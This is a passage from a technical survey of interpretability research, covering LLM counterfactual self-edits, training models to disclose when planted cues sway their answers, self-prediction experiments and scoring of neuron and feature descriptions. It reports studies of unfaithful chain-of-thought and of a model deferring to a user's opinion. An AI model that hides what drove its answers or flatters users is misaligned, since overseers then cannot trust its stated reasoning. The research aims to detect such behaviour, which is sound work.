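*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could write counterfactual edits themselves. A model first judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. It then had to change the details so that it would have given the opposite answer. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible combinations. The researchers ran the models on every combination, so they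 knew which edits would work.

They called an edit valid if the model changed its answer when it saw the new details in a separate conversation. For each valid edit, they also measured how much further it went than the smallest valid edit, and divided the difference by the largest distance between any two cases in the dataset.

When the prompt asked only for an edit that would change the answer, nearly all the edits were valid. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 percent on all three tasks, but its edits overshot by an average of 16 percent of the full range on income, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When it had to raise a house's price above the threshold, it proposed the biggest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. Knowing that big houses cost more is enough to suggest that edit, so the edit doesn't show where o3's own threshold lies.

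When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. The valid edits were close to the minimum, but this is partly because a small edit works only if the case was already near the threshold. Averaged over models and tasks, the models found the smallest edit 15 percent of the time.

A model that knew where its answers changed could make a small edit that still changed its answer. Without that knowledge, it can make a large edit, which will almost certainly work, or a small one, which usually won't. Mayne and colleagues checked two other possible explanations. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under every wording, so an unstable threshold wasn't the main problem. When asked to compare distances, o3 always picked the nearest of four cases, so it could do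 the necessary arithmetic.

The models didn't seem to be predicting their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the decision belonged to another model that it couldn't consult. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for knowing what it would do in a separate conversation. The seven models are now old, but this explanation may still apply.

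### Counterfactual simulation training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts train a model to write reasoning that lets a predictor guess its answer to an edited question. The main version uses planted cues and has five steps:

1. Make pairs of inputs. The original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the edited one doesn't. Every question has two options, so if removing the cue changes the answer, the new answer must be the other option.
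2. Run the target model on both inputs, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Show a predictor the original question, reasoning and answer, and have it guess the answer to the edited question. A second prediction without the reasoning serves as the baseline.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong guess, have the target model rewrite it to say openly that the cue influenced the answer. The model gets up to ten attempts, until the predictor guesses correctly.
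5. Train the model to produce the successful reasoning and to avoid the misleading reasoning, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The loss in step 5 is

$$L = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ are the successful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are the misleading reasoning and its answer. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the successful reasoning, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to write the misleading reasoning. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or hurt the predictor relative to the baseline. $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The training data also includes many of the model's existing answers to the edited questions, to discourage the model from changing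 them.

Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised the share of cue-driven answers that the predictor identified from the model's reasoning. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, this share (recall) rose from 12 to 87 percent. False alarms stayed below 3 percent, so the model hadn't simply learned to attribute every answer to the cue. The baseline predictor's performance hardly changed, which suggests that the improvement came from the reasoning and not from different answers. The training also helped with cues and datasets it hadn't included.

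Hase and Potts combine recall and false alarms in one score:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning that used the same predictor but only rewarded good samples. On unfamiliar cues, G-mean reached 81 percent with rewriting and about 67 percent without it. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting barely changed its length.

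The method helped much less with generic edits, such as asking which option is "least" likely instead of "most" likely. The predictor's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. On SNLI, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on one set of ethics questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On another ethics set and a set of legal questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. On MMLU, accuracy didn't improve. Hase and Potts also found that training on cues didn't help with generic edits, or vice versa.

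The format of the cue questions probably explains much of this contrast. They have only two options, so one sentence saying that the cue influenced the answer gives the predictor all the information it needs. No such sentence exists for a generic edit, because the predictor has to work out how the model would handle a different question. The rise from 12 to 87 percent therefore shows that a model can learn to make one kind of disclosure at the right times, which is a narrower skill than explaining itself.

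Even this disclosure was hard to teach for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it "INCORRECT". Training Qwen3-235B raised G-mean from 34 to 72 percent for cues that favored an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues that argued against one. The negative cues changed its answer almost as often (18 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the positive cues), so weak influence doesn't explain the difference. Hase and Potts suspect the model has trouble with negation.

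### Training on edits to real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of edits, using the results of CHIVE's investigations. In the simpler version, the model sees one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and is asked whether the edit would change a particular behavior. It answers "Yes" or "No." They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions from investigations by Claude Opus. They trained Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 questions from investigations it ran on itself, so its gains couldn't come from copying a stronger investigator.

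Both models improved substantially on new conversations. They also improved on transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models in risky scenarios, although none of the training data came from it. On every set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from reading the same transcripts.

The training also carried over to planted hints. The table shows how often each model answered that removing the hint would change the response, both when it would and when it wouldn't. The hint is a user's opinion about a personal conflict in the first pair of columns and a cue in an MMLU question in the second.

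| Predictor | Opinion mattered (%) | Opinion didn't matter (%) | Cue mattered (%) | Cue didn't matter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

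Before training, the small model almost always answered "Yes" and the large one rarely did. Training made both better at distinguishing opinions that had changed their answers from those that had not, but the large model still missed 89 percent of the opinions that had changed its answer. Most of its improvement showed only in its probabilities. It often gave "Yes" a higher probability when the opinion had mattered than when it had not, but not high enough to make "Yes" the more likely answer.

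#### Open-ended explanations

A yes/no answer helps only if someone has already thought of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to explain in their own words why they behaved as they did. Each training example was a structured report of an investigation that listed the likely causes, the rejected hypotheses and the experiments that supported each conclusion.

On the hint questions, this training taught Qwen3-8B to attribute its answer to the user's opinion, but not to recognize when the opinion had mattered. Before training, it gave this explanation about 1 percent of the time. Afterwards, it did so in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion mattered and 82 percent of those where it didn't. A study that measured only how often the model admitted to being influenced would have recorded a large improvement. Qwen3.5-397B did improve, with accuracy across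 both kinds of hint rising from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus.

The researchers then gave explanations of behavior in held-out conversations to five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The untrained models' explanations had made no difference.

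The format of the training examples may have encouraged this. The report on the `randomNum` error, for instance, includes success rates that an investigator had measured. A trained model writing about a new conversation hasn't run any experiments, but it has learned to write as though it had. An explanation's rough guesses about what matters in the prompt could still help a weak predictor, but a strong one can make better guesses from the transcript alone, so it loses accuracy when it relies on the explanation.

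The researchers warn that their tests may understate what the models learned, because a mostly correct explanation may not address the particular edit being tested. When they looked only at behaviors with a single clear trigger, the trained models' explanations included that trigger more often than the untrained models' explanations did. They consider this result preliminary because the same pipeline produced the training data and the test.

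### Self-trained and cross-trained predictors

A model could learn to predict its own behavior the way an outside observer would, by finding patterns in examples of it. To test whether the model also has privileged access to information that isn't in those examples, researchers train a second model on the same examples and check whether the first model predicts itself better than the second one does.

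Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and trained models on tens of thousands of examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for Llama. General ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did.

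The same paper also reports that Llama scored slightly lower than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" (74.5 percent versus 76.5 percent). Later papers cite different results from the study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the main result as evidence of access to internal information, while Karvonen and colleagues cite the hint result as a case of no privileged access. Both descriptions are accurate, but the hint result is closer to the explanations that most of this research studies.

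Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that Qwen3-8B had a large advantage over Llama 3.1 8B in predicting how hints affect Qwen3-8B's own answers. They added "Hint: B" or a similar line to MMLU questions and trained both models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right 8.9 percent of the time.

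Karvonen and colleagues then ran the comparison on CHIVE's more varied edits with a similar pair of models. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 24,000 questions about each model, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did. They suggest the effect may be fragile, or that varied tasks require more training before it appears.

#### Predictions that follow changes in behavior

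Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, which makes the original training labels out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this to test for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing part of a prompt would change its response, using labels from the model before training. They penalized changes to its ordinary behavior, but some of it changed anyway. They then looked at cases where the old labels disagreed with the model's current behavior.

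In those cases, the model's predictions matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals, even though it had trained only on the old labels. Training without the penalty changed the model's behavior more and did not produce this result.

The new behavior might simply have been easier to predict. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the changed model's behavior. On the hint task, the copy was correct 78.5 percent of the time, while the changed model predicted its own behavior correctly about 88 percent of the time. This is a stricter comparison than those with Llama or GPT-4o, because the copy started out identical to the model it was predicting.

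Even labels from a different model worked to some extent. When all the labels came from Llama, whose labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent of examples, Qwen's predictions still matched its own behavior better than they matched the labels. But the wrong labels reduced the accuracy of its predictions from 88 to 69 percent.

#### Self-simulation as an explanation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally producing the answer it would have given, then identifying the property it was asked about. Qwen3-8B could predict how it would answer without a hint by working out its answer to the question alone. An outside model trying the same thing would tend to produce its own answer rather than Qwen3-8B's. Guo and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Activations that shifted the model's answer when copied from one prompt to another also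 shifted its prediction about itself, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions.

Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Binder's models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a movie review, perhaps because a long response is too much to simulate before giving an answer. Most CHIVE behaviors occur in long responses too. Self-simulation would also explain the weaker result for refusals in Guo's study, since refusals depend on free-form text rather than a single letter. But it doesn't obviously explain why Binder's models had no advantage on hints while Li's did.

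In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, so some of a model's advantage over unrelated models in describing its own features may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation counts as privileged access but argue that it doesn't show a model monitors its own internal states. They also found that some other tests of introspection don't require privileged access. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behavior without special training, though performance varies across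 models and tasks.

### What the training may be rewarding

A model's score may rise because its reports have become more accurate, because its behavior has changed to match them, or because its explanations have become better suited to a particular predictor.

An example from Hase and Potts shows why the first two can be hard to separate. A woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving, and the user suggested in the prompt that this wasn't a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating it was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer. The new reasoning correctly implies that the answer would be different without the user's opinion. But the model may now reach its answer differently, by forming a view and then deferring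 to the user. If so, the reasoning describes the trained model accurately without revealing how the original model decided.

Experimenters can check for changes in behavior by comparing the model's answers before and after training, on both the original and the edited inputs. In Guo's hint experiment, both answers stayed the same for about 86 percent of training questions with the penalty and about 54 percent without it. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring predictions against the original, untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues tried a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's behavior almost unchanged. The penalty made the model's predictions neither better nor worse, which suggests that changes in behavior weren't responsible for its gains. Binder and colleagues also checked whether training had made their models' behavior more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The self-prediction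 advantage remained when they compared sets of responses that were about equally varied.

An experimenter can find out whether explanations exploit a predictor by testing them on predictors that had no part in the training. This matters for counterfactual simulation training, because the main experiments with gpt-oss-120b used Qwen3-235B both to select the reasoning and to score the results. The predictors should also differ in ability, because the open-ended training by Karvonen and colleagues would have looked successful if they had used only weak predictors.

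Even accurate predictions may rest on general patterns, such as a tendency to follow hints on difficult questions. Cross-training or a classifier that sees only the input can detect this. Another check is to change the model's behavior without giving it new examples of explanations, because a model that had only memorized patterns in its old behavior should then fail. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to respond more like Claude, then tested it on prompts where its behavior had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to answer nonsense questions that it had never been trained to explain, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from them 90.5 percent of the time.

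The yes/no training on CHIVE data didn't pass the cross-training test, so the models probably learned patterns that an outsider could learn too. Their predictions can still be useful, but there is less reason to expect them to stay accurate if the models' behavior changes.

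## Feature descriptions scored by predicting activations

A description of a feature also implies predictions, but about the feature's activations instead of the model's answers. Researchers usually test these predictions on texts that weren't used to write the description, rather than by editing a particular input. A predictor guesses how the feature responds to the texts, and the researchers compare the guesses with the real activations.

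### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI and applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data through the model, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and record the neuron's activation at every token.
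2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a predictor, also GPT-4, and have it estimate the neuron's activation at every token of some new excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the estimated and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

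If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the estimate, the score over all the tokens in all the new excerpts is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. Doubling every estimate, or adding the same amount to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. The predictor therefore doesn't need to get the scale right, but it does need to put its high values at the right tokens.

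The new excerpts are usually five on which the neuron is highly active and five chosen at random. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that neurons tend to activate rarely, so a purely random sample may contain almost no activity to predict.

When OpenAI announced *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, it reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The average score in one layer was 0.147. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no accurate short description, so a low score doesn't always mean that GPT-4 missed a pattern.

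### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the predictor has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less, detection and fuzzing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, working with features from sparse autoencoders. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so whether a feature is active matters more than how active it is. Both tests therefore require only yes/no answers from the predictor.

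In detection, the predictor sees the description and five short, unmarked excerpts, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the predictor decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are correct if the feature was active on those tokens.

The instructions for both tests include worked examples. In one, the description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

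| Excerpt | Detection answer | Marked tokens in fuzzing | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caption about the tight end Rob Gronkowski | Yes | "tight end" | Yes |
| A report of a defensive end speaking at a media day | No | "defensive", "to the" | No |
| A list of players on an offensive line | Yes | "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | Yes |

Applying a description is hard, even in these model answers. Neither the second excerpt nor the third mentions a tight end, but only the third counts as a match in detection.

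Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by simulation, using the cheaper of two ways to run it. For one sparse autoencoder, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, where guessing scores 0.5. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with people's ratings of how well each description fitted the texts was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, and 0.59 for detection.

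The tests can disagree about the same description. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as responding to linking verbs, mostly in formal or descriptive writing. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the predictor could see that a marked "is" was a linking verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs are common and the description doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another feature responded to parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where recognizing a marked web address was enough, but 0.19 on simulation, where the predictor had to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

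The choice of examples in step 2 also affects what a description covers. When Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model only the strongest examples for one feature, it wrote that the feature was about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and including these in the description raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Testing only on the strongest examples would have hidden this gap in the first description. But for a feature about food and leftovers, using the wider range of examples produced a much worse description than using only the strongest ones.

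### Errors that a high simulation score can hide

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's study. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits it and on no other text, and looked for exceptions of both kinds. To find text that fitted the description but didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 suitable words or phrases and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description.

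Precision, the proportion of texts fitting the description that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the proportion of activating texts that fitted the description, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. For example, one neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", and it was also active in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions contained information, but they were wrong far more often than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

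Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them perfectly. Only a random excerpt that happens to contain "2001" can expose the error. If a proportion $q$ of texts contain it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

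$$1 - (1 - q)^5$$

If 0.1 percent of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 percent. An experimenter would need almost 700 random texts for an even chance of finding the error. If the texts were sampled from the description instead, about half would contain "2001", and the experimenter would find the error almost immediately.

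Even when a random excerpt contains "2001", the score may barely change. Suppose the ten excerpts contain 640 tokens, and the neuron is equally active on one "2000" in each of the five strongest excerpts and inactive elsewhere. If the predicted activations also include a single "2001", the score would be about 0.91. The description would still rank among the best in the study, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

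Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so a description that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.8. All the descriptions came from the top 0.6 percent of neurons, so this doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative in general. A comparison that included descriptions scoring near zero might well find a positive correlation.

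The test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim for its descriptions. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Some of the missed activations may be weak ones that nobody had tried to describe. The low precision is harder to dismiss, because a neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns should respond to "herself".

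Another possibility is that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to combine the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions, and F1 rose to 0.73. But a classifier using 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Information about a concept seems to be spread across many neurons, and those whose descriptions mention it have only a small advantage over random ones.

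How much these errors matter depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to predict a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages will rarely encounter "2001", and the simulation score fairly reflects that. But the description would mislead someone who uses it to decide what the neuron represents, and they might conclude that the model treats the two years alike.

### Features of networks with random weights

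Even an accurate description may not reveal anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. They then generated descriptions for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing.

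In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained network. In the smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage. A control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared scored near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

The high scores for random networks may be correct. A network with random weights still responds consistently to "eagle", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores didn't reflect this difference. A high average therefore shows that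 the descriptions predict activations, but not that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a random network for comparison.

### Scores that change with the settings

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. To find out how much, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one of four settings: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, or the description's wording. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

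$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the setting changes. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score across settings. A value near 0 means a feature's score under one setting does not help predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

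In each cell, the first number is for features of Pythia-160M and the second is for features of Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
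| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation and detection scores. But drawing a new random set of examples gave individual features simulation scores that were almost unrelated to their old ones. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. Scores also varied between collections of text. Some of that variation may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain why scores disagreed between two general collections of web text.

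Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose original descriptions had scored above 0.35, then generated new descriptions with GPT-4 and the original prompt. The new descriptions averaged only 0.23. A weaker predictor probably accounts for some of the drop, but selecting for high scores also tends to pick neurons whose scores were high partly by luck. The same effect may have contributed to the poor results for the 300 neurons Huang and colleagues tested.

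Researchers often use average scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs. For Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7 percent. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that published comparisons may reflect differences in settings rather than design.

The percentages alone don't establish this. The three designs may be about equally easy to describe, and random errors in the scores of single features largely cancel in an average. With 250 features and independent errors, the error in the average would be about one-sixteenth of the error in a single score. Changing the collection of texts is more serious because it can shift every score in the same direction. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the texts, so averages from papers that used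 different texts aren't comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the texts, the number of draws and at least one measure of stability.

### Rules that never read the description

Repeating a test under different settings can't reveal a flaw they all share. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) looked for such flaws by testing rules that ignore both the description and the text. (A different Chen is the first author of *Do Models Explain Themselves?*) The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions and their scores.

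In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, a program marks tokens in each text. In texts that activate the feature, it marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the excerpt's highest activation. In the other texts, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the program leaves unmarked in the activating texts, so the wrongly marked texts had more marks (3.6 on average) than the correctly marked ones (1.9). For one feature, every wrongly marked text had two marks and every correctly marked text had one.

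Chen's simplest rule answers "no" if an excerpt has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to wrongly marked texts, and "yes" otherwise. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correctly and wrongly marked texts, was 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. The rule needs to know the number of marks in advance, but a version that infers it from the marks in the whole test scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. It's unclear whether that version beats the language models on a small set of Gemma features.

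Other tests had different giveaways.

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation on Neuronpedia's short excerpts | Predict activity only at the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 |
| Simulation on OpenAI's neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five excerpts and nowhere else | 0.227 | 0.160 |

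The middle-token rule works because Neuronpedia centers most of its GPT-2 excerpts on the strongest activation. The last rule works because OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first. GPT-4 made its predictions without access to that order, so it couldn't have used this rule.

#### Whether the shortcuts affected published results

These results show that a high score is possible without a description, but not that the language models got theirs that way. When Chen gave correctly and wrongly marked texts the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama evidently hadn't been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the marks' positions, since it accepted correctly marked texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Such texts may also be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance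 rate fell by only about 4 points on the same texts. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's excerpts without descriptions scored 83 percent as high as one trained with descriptions, so a predictor trained on this kind of data could learn the shortcuts.

Chen doesn't show that any published ranking of features or autoencoders is wrong. For 49 features, scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on excerpts without the position giveaway, and the planned test found no evidence that the giveaway had changed the order. This is weak reassurance, because the test also found no harm in any of 200 attempts when Chen deliberately added a position cue for half the features. The added cue had little effect on the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would detect a cue with a large effect.

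Chen also rescored two autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, one with 131,000 features and one with 16,000. Paulo and colleagues had reported a small advantage for the larger one (0.76 against 0.73). In Chen's run the smaller one scored higher, but the gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Removing the giveaway in the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. The giveaway therefore doesn't explain the published difference, though Chen's run doesn't confirm that difference either.

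### Better test texts and controls

Generating test texts from a description, as Huang and colleagues did, can show that the description is too broad. In EleutherAI's version, a language model writes ten texts that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. For many descriptions, the texts failed to activate the feature, although the model that wrote them may have been part of the cause. This method can't detect a description that is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but the description mentions only "don't". Every text written from the description will activate the feature, so the test will miss the "won't" case. Huang and colleagues therefore also searched for texts that activated the neuron.

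Experimenters can also choose texts that nearly fit the description but don't activate the feature. Most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of text, so a random excerpt will rarely contain "stop", and even the broad description "the word 'stop'" will correctly rule it out. A sentence such as "The bus will stop here" would show that the description is too broad. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. suggest finding such texts automatically by looking for ones that activate similar features. EleutherAI also suggests replacing an activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature.

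Harder texts also require a more capable predictor. In EleutherAI's first fuzzing tests, the wrong marks were on inactive tokens in texts that activated the feature elsewhere, and the predictor "utterly" failed to recognize them as wrong. A low score on near misses may therefore reflect a weak predictor rather than a poor description.

Removing the giveaways requires preparing the texts differently. For fuzzing, Chen's remedy is to give both kinds of text the same distribution of marks. For simulation, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web pages so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in the excerpt. On these "natural windows", the middle-token rule scored only 0.003.

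Swapping in a description from a different feature, called a shuffled description, tests whether the remaining score depends on the description. The main predictor was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. On the natural windows, it scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using what the descriptions said.

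Half the excerpts were random and mostly inactive, so a predictor could still raise its score just by recognizing which excerpts were active, without knowing which tokens mattered. Chen therefore separates the score into the part earned within excerpts and the part earned between them. For Jev, 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within excerpts, so it was mostly identifying the right tokens.

Chen recommends reporting the best description-free rule beside every score. A score counts as evidence for a description only if the real description beats that rule on the same texts and a shuffled description doesn't. The comparison is only as good as the rules researchers think to try. A description can also pass without being very accurate, because a shuffled description is usually about something unrelated. For example, "years 2000 and 2001" could easily pass for a neuron that responds only to "2000",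 unless some of the test texts contain "2001".

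## Feature descriptions tested by changing the feature

A description can predict a feature's activations perfectly without explaining what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. Either way, the description would get the same simulation score. The neuron might also have no effect on the output, because nothing later in the network depends on it.

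To find out whether the network uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and see what happens to the output. This is the same idea as editing a question, except that the edit is inside the model.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two inputs

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions with interchange interventions, in which the model processes one input while a neuron takes the value it had on another. They illustrate the method with a neuron described as responding to years:

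1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value. The model outputs 2001.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is". It outputs 2024.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the neuron's value with the one from step 1.
4. Check the output. If it is now 2001, the model was using this neuron to represent the year. If it is still 2024, or anything else, the neuron didn't carry the year in a form that determined the answer.

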